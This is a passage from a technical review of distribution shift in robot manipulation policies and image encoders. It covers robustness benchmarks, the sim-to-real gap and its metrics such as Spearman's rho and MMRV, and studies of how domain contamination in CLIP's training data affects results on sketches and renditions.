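All the changes above are in place when an attempt begins. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has 22 of these fixed shifts and another 20 that occur while the robot is working. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts with a fixed obstruction in front of the target, and in 96 per cent with a temporary one. Moving the camera partway through was also less harmful than moving it beforehand, with Cosmos Policy succeeding in 76 per cent of attempts instead of 38. By then the policy has already done part of the task from the usual view, and some of the camera movements are brief.

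A policy can have more difficulty when an object is moved during a run than when it is moved beforehand, because the policy has to revise a movement it has already begun. LingBot-VA succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts when the receiving object started in a new place, but in 29 per cent when it moved during the run.

One experiment helps to explain the losses from camera movement. After the camera moved, the testers kept giving the policy the last image from before the movement for about an eighth of a normal run. π0.5's success rose from 16 to 39 per cent, and Cosmos Policy's from 76 to 86 per cent. For these policies, an old image from the familiar viewpoint was more useful than a current one from a new viewpoint. OpenVLA-OFT did worse with the old image, but holding the image also halved its success when nothing in the scene had changed.

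### One new object or a changed image

The finger's encoder describes the whole scene in ten numbers, so a change to one object can disturb what those numbers convey about everything else. An object-centric encoder is meant to prevent this by giving each object its own vector. Its output is a set

r(x) = {z₁, z₂, …, z_K}

in which every vector has the same format. One small model f can then predict the properties of each object from that object's vector alone: ŷ_k = f(z_k).

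Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested whether such encoders limit their errors to the new object when one object is new. They trained 200 encoders, using four designs, five sets of synthetic images and ten random starts for each combination. They then froze the encoders and trained small predictors of properties such as position, size and colour. Because the vectors have no fixed order, a matching algorithm paired each prediction with a true object to minimise the total error.

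In the single-object tests, one object in each image had a new colour, a texture in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or a shape absent from training. The encoders usually still separated the objects, although new textures sometimes made the separation less accurate. Predictions often became much worse for the altered object but stayed about as good as before for the others.

Changes to the whole image had less predictable effects. Dittadi and colleagues covered part of the scene with a grey square, added more objects, or cropped the image and enlarged the rest. The first two changes had little effect on how well the encoders separated the objects, but cropping often made the separation much worse. All three changes made predictions worse by about as much as altering a single object had, but the loss now extended beyond one object.

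The team also retrained the predictors on altered images while keeping the encoders frozen. This did not significantly improve results in the single-object tests and improved them only slightly in the whole-image tests. The encoders' vectors had therefore become less accurate, as expected under an unseen shift, because the encoders had trained only on unaltered images.

These results suggest that an object-centric encoder would help a robot when an unfamiliar object lies beside the target, but not when the target itself looks unfamiliar. That would make little difference to the finger, because its arena holds only one cube. The study also does not establish that the separate vectors confined the damage. The 50 ordinary autoencoders trained for comparison showed a similar trend, but many of their predictions were too poor on unaltered images to support a firm conclusion.

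### Combining changes

Real scenes often differ from the training scenes in several ways at once. To find out whether two changes make each other worse, a tester needs four success rates: s₀ without changes, s_A and s_B under each change alone, and s_AB under both. If each change removes a fixed share of the successes regardless of the other, then

s_AB = s_A × s_B / s₀

With s₀ = 100 per cent, s_A = 80 per cent and s_B = 60 per cent, this gives 48 per cent. If every attempt that fails under A also fails under B, the rate stays at 60 per cent, the same as under B alone. A rate below 48 per cent means that the two changes make each other worse.

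Xie and colleagues compared each pair of changes with the harder of the two alone. In simulation, 16 of 21 pairs came within 6 per cent of the harder change, so the failures overlapped heavily. On the real robot, the success rate was 52.8 per cent with a new table texture alone, 55.6 per cent when a new background was added to it and 50.0 per cent when new distractors were added instead. The formula predicts about 51 and 46 per cent for these pairs, and the robot made too few attempts for the results to favour either explanation.

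Fei and colleagues found interactions when they tested 15 pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts per condition. They measured the covariance between the two changes among successful attempts, which is negative exactly when s_AB is below the value in the formula. It was negative for every pair, and statistically significant for 12. The table compares some of their results with the formula's predictions, which are based on the model's 97.1 per cent success rate without changes.

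| Pair of changes | Harder change alone | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and light | 82% | 73% | 67% |
| Light and camera | 57% | 48% | 40% |
| Background and camera | 57% | 51% | 38% |
| Camera and the robot's starting pose | 39% | 23% | 19% |

The two studies may disagree because Xie's simulated policies trained on scenes in which all these factors varied, while OpenVLA-OFT learned the LIBERO tasks under nearly constant conditions.

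Pumacay and colleagues found that success fell by more than 75 per cent when they applied many changes together. This is a large practical loss, but it is not evidence that the changes interact, because two independent changes that each halved the success rate would together reduce it by 75 per cent.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports the largest drop in success. Five policies succeeded 70 to 88 per cent of the time when the clearance and pose of an opening changed, and 87 to 99 per cent of the time when the object had a new colour. With both changes, all five fell to between 9 and 13 per cent. Such different policies are unlikely to share a weakness of such similar size. The pattern would also arise if seven of the eight test tasks had become impossible or nearly so, because succeeding only on the remaining task would give a score of 12.5 per cent.

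Other scores also suggest that the combined tests used different settings from the single ones. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts when only the camera moved during the run, but in 81 per cent when the table also had a new texture and a similar object lay nearby. Extra difficulties should not make a task that much easier. A fair test of combined changes has to reuse the exact values from the single tests, and its designers should check again that each task can be done.

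### Whether the encoder has met the new appearance

These benchmarks count an appearance as new if it is absent from the robot demonstrations, and rarely report whether it was in the encoder's pretraining data. A small drop in performance may therefore show robustness to an appearance the encoder had already seen, even if the benchmark presents it as generalisation to something new.

Colosseum V2 comes closest to comparing the two cases. Morgan and colleagues trained two policies, ACT and π0.5, on the same 100 unaltered demonstrations per task. ACT had no pretraining, so its image encoder had processed only these demonstrations. An altered background was new to every part of ACT, and so was a new object colour unless something else in the demonstrations had that colour. π0.5 had already trained on web images and text for 280,000 steps. Visual changes lowered ACT's score by about 29 points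 on both one-armed and two-armed tasks, and π0.5's by about 8 and 10 points respectively.

The researchers suggest that pretraining and a larger encoder explain the difference. π0.5's encoder has about 400 million parameters and ACT's has 11 million, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of familiarity with an appearance. π0.5 also had fewer points to lose, because it averaged only 12.6 per cent on the unaltered two-armed tasks, compared with 44.5 per cent for ACT. The averages leave out tasks with a baseline below 10 per cent, which only partly corrects this problem.

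Pretraining on varied images doesn't guarantee robustness either. In simulation, Xie and colleagues built policies on CLIP and on R3M, an encoder trained on videos of people. Both policies did well in the training scenes but succeeded much less often in altered ones. CLIP did outperform an encoder trained from scratch when the objects had new textures, a kind of variation common in web photographs.

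*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reserves eight unaltered tasks for evaluation, but according to its appendix, the published policies' training data may already include them. The tasks are therefore known to be new only relative to the benchmark's own additional training data. For each altered value, a report should state whether it appears in the demonstrations and whether it appears in the encoder's training data, though "unknown" is an acceptable answer for the encoder.

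### When the instruction names the colour

Changing an object's colour should not change the correct action unless the instruction mentions the colour. Two of the eight test tasks in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* have instructions that mention a black bowl. If the testers turn the bowl green, the instruction describes an object that is no longer there. The problem can be worse when several objects are present. The objects that Xie and colleagues used for picking included a blue bag of chips and a green one. If both were on the counter and the green one became blue, "pick the blue bag" could refer to either.

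A policy that ignores the instruction would not be affected by the mismatch, and many policies seem to ignore it. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the policy usually still picked up the original one. High success with a recoloured bowl could therefore mean that the policy recognised the bowl despite its colour, or that it ignored the word "black" in the instruction.

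A policy that uses the instruction may fail for the opposite reason. In Morgan and colleagues' tests, rewording the instruction without changing its meaning lowered π0.5's score by 19 to 24 points, but ACT's by less than one. If π0.5 failed to pick up a green bowl when asked for a black one, it might have correctly seen that the bowl was the wrong color.

The simplest remedy is to leave colour out of the instruction, as in "push the cube". If the instruction has to name a colour because the scene contains several cubes, the tester should change the colour word along with the object and count the result as both a visual and a semantic change in the STAR-Gen scheme. To check whether the policy uses the instruction at all, the tester can run two controls, one with a blank instruction and one that asks for a different cube in the same scene.

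## Measuring the gap between simulation and the real world

A policy that tolerates new colours and textures in a simulator may still fail on a real robot, where many conditions change at once. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two gaps. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the real world. The performance gap, also called the sim-to-real gap, is the difference in how well one policy does in each. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, provided the policy does not depend on the conditions that differ.

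### The parts of the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues divide most of the reality gap into a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

G_dyn = E over (s, a) of D( T_sim(·|s, a) ‖ T_real(·|s, a) )

G_perc = E over s of D( O_sim(·|s) ‖ O_real(·|s) )

Here s is a state of the world, a is an action, T is the distribution of the next state, O is the distribution of sensor readings, and D measures how much two distributions differ. An experimenter would estimate the first gap for the finger by putting a real and a simulated cube in the same place, applying the same command to both fingers and comparing where the cubes end up. They would estimate the second gap by comparing the real and simulated camera images before anything moves.

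Each gap has several causes. The middle column of the table follows the survey, and the last column suggests a test for each part.

| Part | How simulators often differ from reality | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Image appearance | Simpler materials and lighting, no lens flare or rolling-shutter distortion | Photograph scenes whose state is known, render the same scenes, and compare the encoder's errors |
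| Sensor noise | Random noise of constant size, although real noise varies with light, heat and motion | Photograph a still scene many times and add the measured variation to simulated images |
| Contact physics | Rigid objects, contact at single points, simplified friction | Keep the rendering the same and change the friction or mass |
| Actuator behaviour | Motors that respond instantly, with no slack in the gears | Replay recorded commands without a policy and compare the joints' paths |
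| Delay | Images and commands that arrive at once | Hold back each simulated image by a fixed number of steps |

Real images with recorded states test vision alone, because nothing moves and the physics cannot affect the result. The labelled photographs of the finger were used for this. An experimenter can also remove vision from a test on the real robot by training a policy on the cube's true position and using a tracking system to supply that position. If the finger still misses, the images are not the cause. The delay between capturing an image and acting on it is easy to overlook, but if it lasts 0.1 seconds, a fingertip travelling at 20 cm per second will have moved 2 cm since the image was taken.

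Replayed commands can also be used to correct a simulator. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, built a simulated copy of a widely used real robot arm. They replayed three recorded trajectories and tuned 14 parameters, a friction and an inertia value for each of seven joints, to minimise

L = Σ over trajectories i and steps t of ‖q_real(i, t) − q_sim(i, t)‖²

where q is the vector of joint angles. They then examined vision separately by giving the π0 policy about 280 pairs of real and simulated frames from the same trajectory. They compared its attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image influences the policy's output. The average similarity was 0.85 out of 1. This suggests that π0 processes the two kinds of image in a similar way, but a corresponding figure for a crude simulator would make it easier to interpret. A policy can also attend to the right object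 and still misjudge its position by a centimetre.

The parts of the gap can make each other worse, as with the combined changes described earlier. Inaccurate physics may leave the cube in unexpected places, and poor vision may prevent the policy from correcting the error.

Which part of the sim-to-real gap matters most depends on the task. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) reports more than 800 real-world trials of policies trained on both simulated and real demonstrations. The results suggest that accurate physics may matter more than realistic images when a robot pushes objects without grasping them. Contact physics would matter far less in a task where a finger only has to reach a fixed cube.

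### Two questions with one name

"Sim-to-real" can refer to how much performance a simulation-trained policy loses on real equipment, or to whether a simulated test predicts the real scores or ranking of policies, wherever they were trained. The finger trials mainly addressed the loss, since their policies had trained only in simulation. REALM addresses prediction, since its policies learned from real demonstrations and its simulator replaces slow and costly tests on real robots.

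A simulator can rank policies correctly even when their performance drops sharply in the real world. For example, if every policy scores exactly 40 points higher in simulation than in reality, the ranking is the same in both.

*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark that would measure both. It cites earlier work in which performance fell by as much as 24 to 30 per cent when policies were transferred to real robots, but reports no experiments of its own. The benchmark would test each policy in matched real and simulated scenes while varying object positions, the number of objects, textures, lighting and camera position.

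One loss for measuring the gap is the squared difference between simulated and real success. Aljalbout and colleagues use the absolute difference. Neither keeps the sign, so a report should also state which score was higher. A small difference doesn't prove that a policy is good, because a policy that always fails in both settings has a difference of zero.

Yang and colleagues also suggest comparing the robot's paths in simulation and the real world. This can reveal a mismatch that success rates don't show, for instance if the simulated finger pushes the cube smoothly to the goal and the real one knocks it there in a series of hits.

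### Measures of agreement

For prediction, the usual measures are linear correlation, rank correlation and the size of ranking mistakes. Pearson's linear correlation between simulated scores x and real scores y is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the means. Spearman's ρ, described earlier, uses only the order of the scores. The third measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a simulated benchmark called SIMPLER:

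MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ| × vᵢⱼ )

Here N is the number of policies, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes its worst ranking mistake, measured by the difference in real-world success between the two policies.

In this invented example, the scores are far apart but the correlation is high.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
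|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 42% |
| B | 80% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 32% |
| D | 60% | 20% |
| E | 50% | 11% |

The mean is 70 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent in reality, a difference of 43 points. Even so, the two sets of results are strongly correlated, with a Pearson coefficient of r = 720 / √(1,000 × 564) = 0.96. Only B and C swap ranks between simulation and reality, so Spearman's ρ is 0.9. B and C differ by 2 points in reality, so each contributes 0.02 to the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which is (0.02 + 0.02) / 5 = 0.008.

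Suppose instead the simulator ranks B and C correctly but reverses D and E, which are 9 points apart. Then ρ is still 0.9, but the MMRV rises to 0.036 because choosing the wrong one of the two would lose more performance.

When the linear correlation is high, simulated scores can also be corrected to predict real ones. The best-fitting line in the example is real = 0.72 × simulated − 23.4, so a new policy that scores 75 per cent in simulation should score about 31 per cent in reality, if it resembles the five policies used to fit the line. Yang and colleagues propose estimating the probability that a policy's real success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, given its simulated score. For example, if nine earlier policies scored above 80 per cent in simulation and six of them exceeded the real-world threshold, the estimated probability for another policy scoring above 80 per cent in simulation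 is 67 per cent.

A few very weak policies can inflate the correlation between simulated and real results, because they fail in both settings and anchor one end of the fitted line. *Tacinf* (2026) compares eight policy variants in simulation and on a real robot. To check for this effect, it recalculates the correlation without two baselines that never succeeded, and the result is still 0.961.

### REALM and an independent comparison

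REALM covers seven skills, such as picking, stacking and opening drawers, and 15 kinds of change to the scene, the object or the instruction. To validate it, Sedlacek and colleagues ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts with three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change. They scored each attempt by how many stages of the task the robot completed. The real and simulated scores correlated strongly (p < 0.001) and were close to equal, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was low.

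With only three policies, a correlation this significant must also reflect differences between tasks. A task that is easy in both simulation and the real world raises the correlation without helping anyone choose a policy. The validation also covered only visual and behavioural changes, so it provides weaker support for REALM's results on reworded instructions.

In about 4,000 simulated attempts per policy, unseen objects had the largest effect on task progress, followed by a new pose of the handled object. Blur, contrast and lighting had the smallest effects. A new camera position had a clear effect but sometimes improved scores, so averaging over policies and tasks could hide the effect. Sedlacek and colleagues therefore measured the size of each effect regardless of its direction.

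*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests rankings more directly. It compares five policies on nine real tabletop tasks and on matching tasks in three simulators, with changes to vision, object layout, language and the handled object. The table gives averages over these changes, but SIMPLER has no test with new objects.

| Simulator | Spearman's ρ (range across changes) | Pearson's r | MMRV |
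|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.90) | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 (0.20 to 0.70) | 0.40 | 0.128 |

Under changes of language, VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real-world tests, but its ranking under visual changes had no correlation with the real one. A single overall score for a simulator would hide this difference. The comparison also covers only five policies, so a random ranking would have a 14 in 120 chance of reaching a ρ of at least 0.7. Each real success rate comes from about 45 attempts, so some of the real rankings may be wrong.

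The study also checked whether the same changes caused the most harm in simulation and on the real robot. On the real robot, new objects caused the most harm and visual changes the least. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena new layouts did far more harm than new objects. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena could therefore choose a good policy but collect the wrong data to improve it.

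### RoboDojo and unmatched tasks

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks and ten of those policies on 18 real ones. The real tasks, which include stacking bowls, inserting a charger and capping a pen, use three types of two-armed robot. Each policy made ten attempts per task from standardised starting layouts, and three evaluators scored every attempt without knowing which policy they were watching.

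The best policy on the real tasks, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 6.9 per cent in simulation. The difference does not measure the effect of transfer, because the real tasks are not copies of the simulated ones and the policies trained on simulated demonstrations for the simulation test and real demonstrations for the real-world test. RoboDojo can therefore measure whether methods that do well in one setting also do well in the other, but not how much performance a simulation-trained policy loses in the real world.

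Chen and colleagues describe the simulation and real-world rankings as only partially aligned. Across the ten policies, average scores in the two settings, which include credit for partly completed tasks, correlate with a ρ of 0.58 and an r of 0.70. Without π0.5, which led these ten in both settings, r falls to 0.47. InternVLA-A1 changed rank the most, from eighth in simulation to second on the real robots.

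Despite this, the MMRV comes to only 0.045, lower than VLA-Arena's average in the comparison above. Nine of the ten policies had real scores of 12 or less out of 100, so even a bad ranking mistake involved a small difference in real scores. An MMRV is hard to interpret without knowing the range of real scores.

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to camera and robot calibration, delay, unstable contact and small errors that build up during an attempt. One policy, DM0, moved so erratically that people had to monitor it closely or intervene. Such movements only lower the score in a simulator but can cause damage on real equipment. Differences between the tasks could also explain the mismatch, and the study's design cannot separate the two explanations. In repeated real tests of three policies, overall scores varied between rounds with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.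 That variation is too small to explain InternVLA-A1's rise but large enough to reverse several close places in the ranking.

### Training on simulated and real data together

Training on both kinds of data can reduce the loss on real equipment, and it also affects robustness to other shifts. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RLinf-Co*, tested a method called RL-Co on a real arm that picks up objects and places them in a bowl. The policy, based on π0.5, first imitates a mixture of 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations. It then practises by trial and error in the simulator while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations, so that it does not forget them:

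total loss = L_RL + β × L_imitation(real demonstrations)

The first term rewards success in simulation, and β sets the weight of the real data. The simulator matched the camera view and layout but was not designed to have realistic materials or lighting.

Shi and colleagues compared RL-Co with imitation of real demonstrations alone and with imitation of real and simulated demonstrations together. They then replaced the objects with new ones, or shifted the arm's starting position by 5 cm and turned it by 30 degrees. The table gives real-world success rates.

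| Training | Familiar conditions | Unseen objects | Unseen starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 71.9% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 31.3% | 55.0% |
| RL-Co | 81.3% | 56.3% | 70.0% |

With unseen objects, RL-Co kept 69 per cent of its usual success rate, compared with 45 per cent for imitation learning on simulated and real data and 35 per cent for imitation learning on real data alone. With unseen starting states, the figures were 86, 80 and 56 per cent. Adding simulated demonstrations produced most of the improvement with new starting states, while trial and error produced most of it with new objects. The starting-state test had only 20 combinations of object and position, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

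The new objects were unseen in the robot's training data, where gloves and bowls were not among the objects to pick up in the real demonstrations. π0.5's image encoder may still have seen such objects, since they are common in web images. Shi and colleagues kept the vision-language part of π0.5 frozen and trained only the part that produces actions, so the simulated images could not have improved the encoder. RL-Co's advantage must therefore come from better use of the representation, such as grasps that work on more shapes.

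Success under familiar conditions depended heavily on the real demonstrations. It fell from 81 to 40 per cent when Shi and colleagues removed them from the second stage, to 12.5 per cent when they removed them from the first, and to 6.25 per cent when they removed them from both. The last figure is the study's closest measure of pure transfer from simulation, although π0.5 had already been trained on data from other real robots.

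In the planar pushing study, joint training worked better when simulated images looked somewhat different from real ones, so more realistic images are not always an advantage. The best policies learned to tell the two apart. This may be because the physics also differs, so a policy that recognises whether it is in simulation or the real world can adjust its movements accordingly.

### Which domain is unfamiliar to the encoder?

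Real photographs were an unseen shift for the finger's encoder, which had trained only on simulated images. The reverse may be true for an encoder pretrained on web photographs, such as CLIP. Its training images contain many real shadows, worn surfaces and camera noise, but presumably far fewer plain computer renderings of robot arms. If a policy trains in a simulator on top of this encoder, moving to a real camera would still be a shift for the policy, but it would bring the encoder's inputs closer to its own training data. However, the web also contains video games and product renderings, so simulated images may be less common in the encoder's training data without being unseen.

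There is some evidence for this at the level of whole policies. Sedlacek and colleagues argue that unrealistic simulator images are out of distribution for policies trained on real data and artificially lower their scores. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* finds that some policies are more sensitive than others to visual differences between simulation and the real world, and recommends matching simulated images to real ones.

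A fine-tuning experiment in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* is also consistent with the reversal. A small amount of further training in REALM raised the average ρ between simulated and real rankings from 0.70 to 0.875 and halved the MMRV to 0.015. Success on some tasks fell, so higher scores alone do not explain the better agreement. Ten demonstrations per task worked best overall. With 20, simulated results were a worse guide to which changes did the most harm than they had been without fine-tuning, possibly because the policies had overfitted to the simulator's tasks.

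These results don't isolate the encoder's effect, because the demonstrations could have taught the policies about the simulator's physics and camera positions as well as its images. The VLM4VLA experiment described earlier suggests another cause of poor results in simulators, since training on real photographs with robot actions improved a frozen encoder's performance in simulation. The reversal is therefore plausible for encoders alone, but it has not been established.

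A direct test would need photographs of scenes with known states, renderings of the same scenes, and two encoders, one trained on photographs and one on simulated images. For each encoder, the tester would train one set of small predictors on the photographs and another on the renderings, then test each set on new images of the same kind, so that no predictor faces a shift between training and testing. Suppose the errors were 0.06 on photographs and 0.09 on renderings with the photograph-trained encoder, and 0.12 and 0.04 with the simulation-trained one (invented figures). Each encoder would then do better on the kind of image it was trained on, which a difference in the general difficulty of the images could not explain.

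## Controlling what a web-scale encoder was trained on

To find out whether simulated images are unfamiliar to a web-trained encoder, a tester has to control what the encoder trains on. This was easy for the finger's small autoencoders but is hard for an encoder trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Researchers have controlled the training data to study a different shift, from photographs to drawings.

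The usual tests for shifts unseen by the encoder date from a time when most image classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million labelled images that are nearly all photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains about 51,000 sketches of the same kinds of object, and ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Both were unseen shifts for a model trained on ImageNet. Current image-text models classify nearly all of ImageNet-R correctly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports zero-shot accuracies of 93.0 per cent for its own model and 95.7 per cent for a competitor, SigLIP 2. But web data contain millions of drawings, so the shift in ImageNet-R may not be unseen for these models.

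Tests with damaged images have the same problem. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and compression errors to photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar damage in LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

### Sample and domain contamination

Training data can overlap with a test in two ways. In sample contamination, it contains exact or near copies of the test images. In domain contamination, it contains other images of the same kind, such as sketches of different objects in a similar style. If the test image shows a purple cube in the middle of the arena, a training image with a purple cube in almost the same place is sample contamination, while one with a purple cube elsewhere is domain contamination.

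Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied how near-duplicates of test images in the training data affect CLIP's accuracy. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their vectors from a CLIP encoder. About 3.1 per cent of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04 per cent had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified 35 per cent of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69 per cent when it contained a duplicate.

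That difference could have another cause, since sketches with many close matches may simply show more common objects. The team therefore retrained CLIP without the closest images. For each test image t, they removed every web image x that was more similar to t than anything in ImageNet was:

remove x if s(t, x) > max over x′ in ImageNet of s(t, x′)

For ImageNet-Sketch, removing training images that closely resembled a test image cut 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14 per cent. Close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. However, many sketches that did not closely resemble a test image remained in the training data.

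### Removing the drawings

Some of the same researchers then tried to remove the whole domain from the training data (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*).

1. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and 12,000 from existing test sets. An image was "natural" if it kept fine surface texture and a "rendition" if its textures were flat or simplified. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, were "ambiguous".
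2. They used 13,000 of the labels to train domain classifiers, one to pick out natural images and another to pick out renditions. They made each classifier so strict that 98 per cent of the validation images it accepted were correct. At this setting the classifiers missed more than half of the images they were looking for.
3. They ran the classifiers on LAION-200M. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The remaining images, almost two thirds of the total, went into neither set.
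4. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because some contained images from the wrong domain. In a labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous.
5. They trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural, on a random sample of LAION-200M of the same size, and on mixtures in which renditions replaced some of the natural images.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy, averaged over five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets.

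| Training set (57 million images each) | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned | Renditions, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% | 40.5% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The encoder trained without them did slightly better than the random-sample model on natural images, so it was not worse in general. It also generalised to renditions to some extent, since guessing would give at most 0.5 per cent on any of the rendition tests. The gap looked smaller on the original tests, probably because some of their images were wholly or partly photographic.

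LAION-Natural lacks both renditions and ambiguous images, so comparing it with the random sample does not isolate the effect of either. The mixture in the last row contains no images that the classifiers left as ambiguous, yet models trained on it match those trained on the random sample when tested on renditions, so clear renditions are enough to close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each set, and some of the gain could come from renditions of objects that LAION-Natural rarely shows. This probably explains little of the gain, because the models did about equally well on photographs of largely the same classes.

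Classifier errors probably make the gap look too small. If 2 per cent of LAION-Natural is misclassified, that is about a million images, and any renditions among them would have helped the model that was supposed to be trained without them.

The largest models in the experiment trained on 57 million images, one seventh of the number used for the original CLIP. On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as the mixed-data model, and this ratio was stable from 4 to 57 million training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect the result to hold at larger scales. The trend supports this expectation, but they tested only one size of encoder, and some newer encoders have trained on billions of images. The study's 28 or so CLIP models took about 8,000 hours of processing on A100 chips. Testers without that much computing power have to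 sort the test images instead, for instance by image-text alignment.

The boundary between the two categories is also unclear. When two more people labelled 3,000 of the images, the majority label matched the original 93 per cent of the time. More importantly for robotics, the labelling rule also counts high-quality computer renderings with fine texture as "natural". Testing an encoder trained on LAION-Natural would therefore not settle whether simulated images are unfamiliar to an encoder trained only on photographs. Settling that would require a classifier that separates photographs from computer graphics.

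### Effective robustness

A model can do better on sketches because it handles the shift better or because it is a better classifier overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure to separate the two. They plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet models on the ordinary test set against their accuracy on a shifted one and fitted a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

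ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that a standard model with the same acc₁ would have. The line is straight on a logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)):

logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90 to 76 per cent. The second has the higher shifted accuracy. With an invented baseline of w = 1 and b = −0.6, standard models with the same initial accuracies would score about 69 and 83 per cent under the shift, so the first model has an effective robustness of +6 points and the second −7.

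A change to a model's training could raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets, so a high ρ does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set that a training method produces. Among the methods they examined, only training on more diverse data improved robustness to several of their shifts that use unmodified images, and it did not always help.

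Mayilvahanan and colleagues used this kind of plot to compare their CLIP models with ImageNet models, with accuracy on ImageNet's validation images on the horizontal axis. One panel shows average accuracy on three shifted sets of natural images on the vertical axis, and all the CLIP models lie at a similar height above the ImageNet line. The other panel shows average accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. In that panel, the models trained on LAION-Natural are the lowest of the CLIP models and much closer to the ImageNet line than those trained on renditions. The number of training images is unlikely to explain this difference, because *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution moves a model along its line but not above it.

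*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that effective robustness is usually measured with a single in-distribution test set, which is a problem when models have different training data. ImageNet's validation images are in-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on the web. A web-trained model may therefore lie above the line partly because its ImageNet accuracy, plotted on the horizontal axis, understates its in-distribution accuracy. This affects comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet models more than comparisons among CLIP models trained on subsets of LAION.

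### Why removing near-duplicates changed so little

Accuracy on sketches barely fell in the 2023 results but more than halved in the 2024 results. They differ because the pruned training sets from 2023 still contained many renditions. The team found at least 11 million when they ran the new domain classifiers on those sets.

The 2023 experiment therefore removed most of the sample contamination but left the domain contamination. CLIP needed renditions of some kind in its training data to do well on the test sketches, but not close copies of them. Sketches were still a seen shift after the 2023 pruning and became an unseen one only with LAION-Natural. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to the scale and diversity of its data. The LAION-Natural result is compatible with that explanation if diversity includes style.

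Training on photographs improves accuracy on renditions, but inefficiently. The team also added renditions to fixed numbers of photographs. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings, but adding a few renditions still helped more than adding many more photographs.

### Training on some drawings but not others

The pruned training sets from 2023 raise the narrower question of whether an encoder trained on photographs of dogs and cats, but on sketches of cats only, can recognise a sketch of a dog. Such a sketch combines familiar values in a new way, like the blue cube on the right of the arena in the earlier example.

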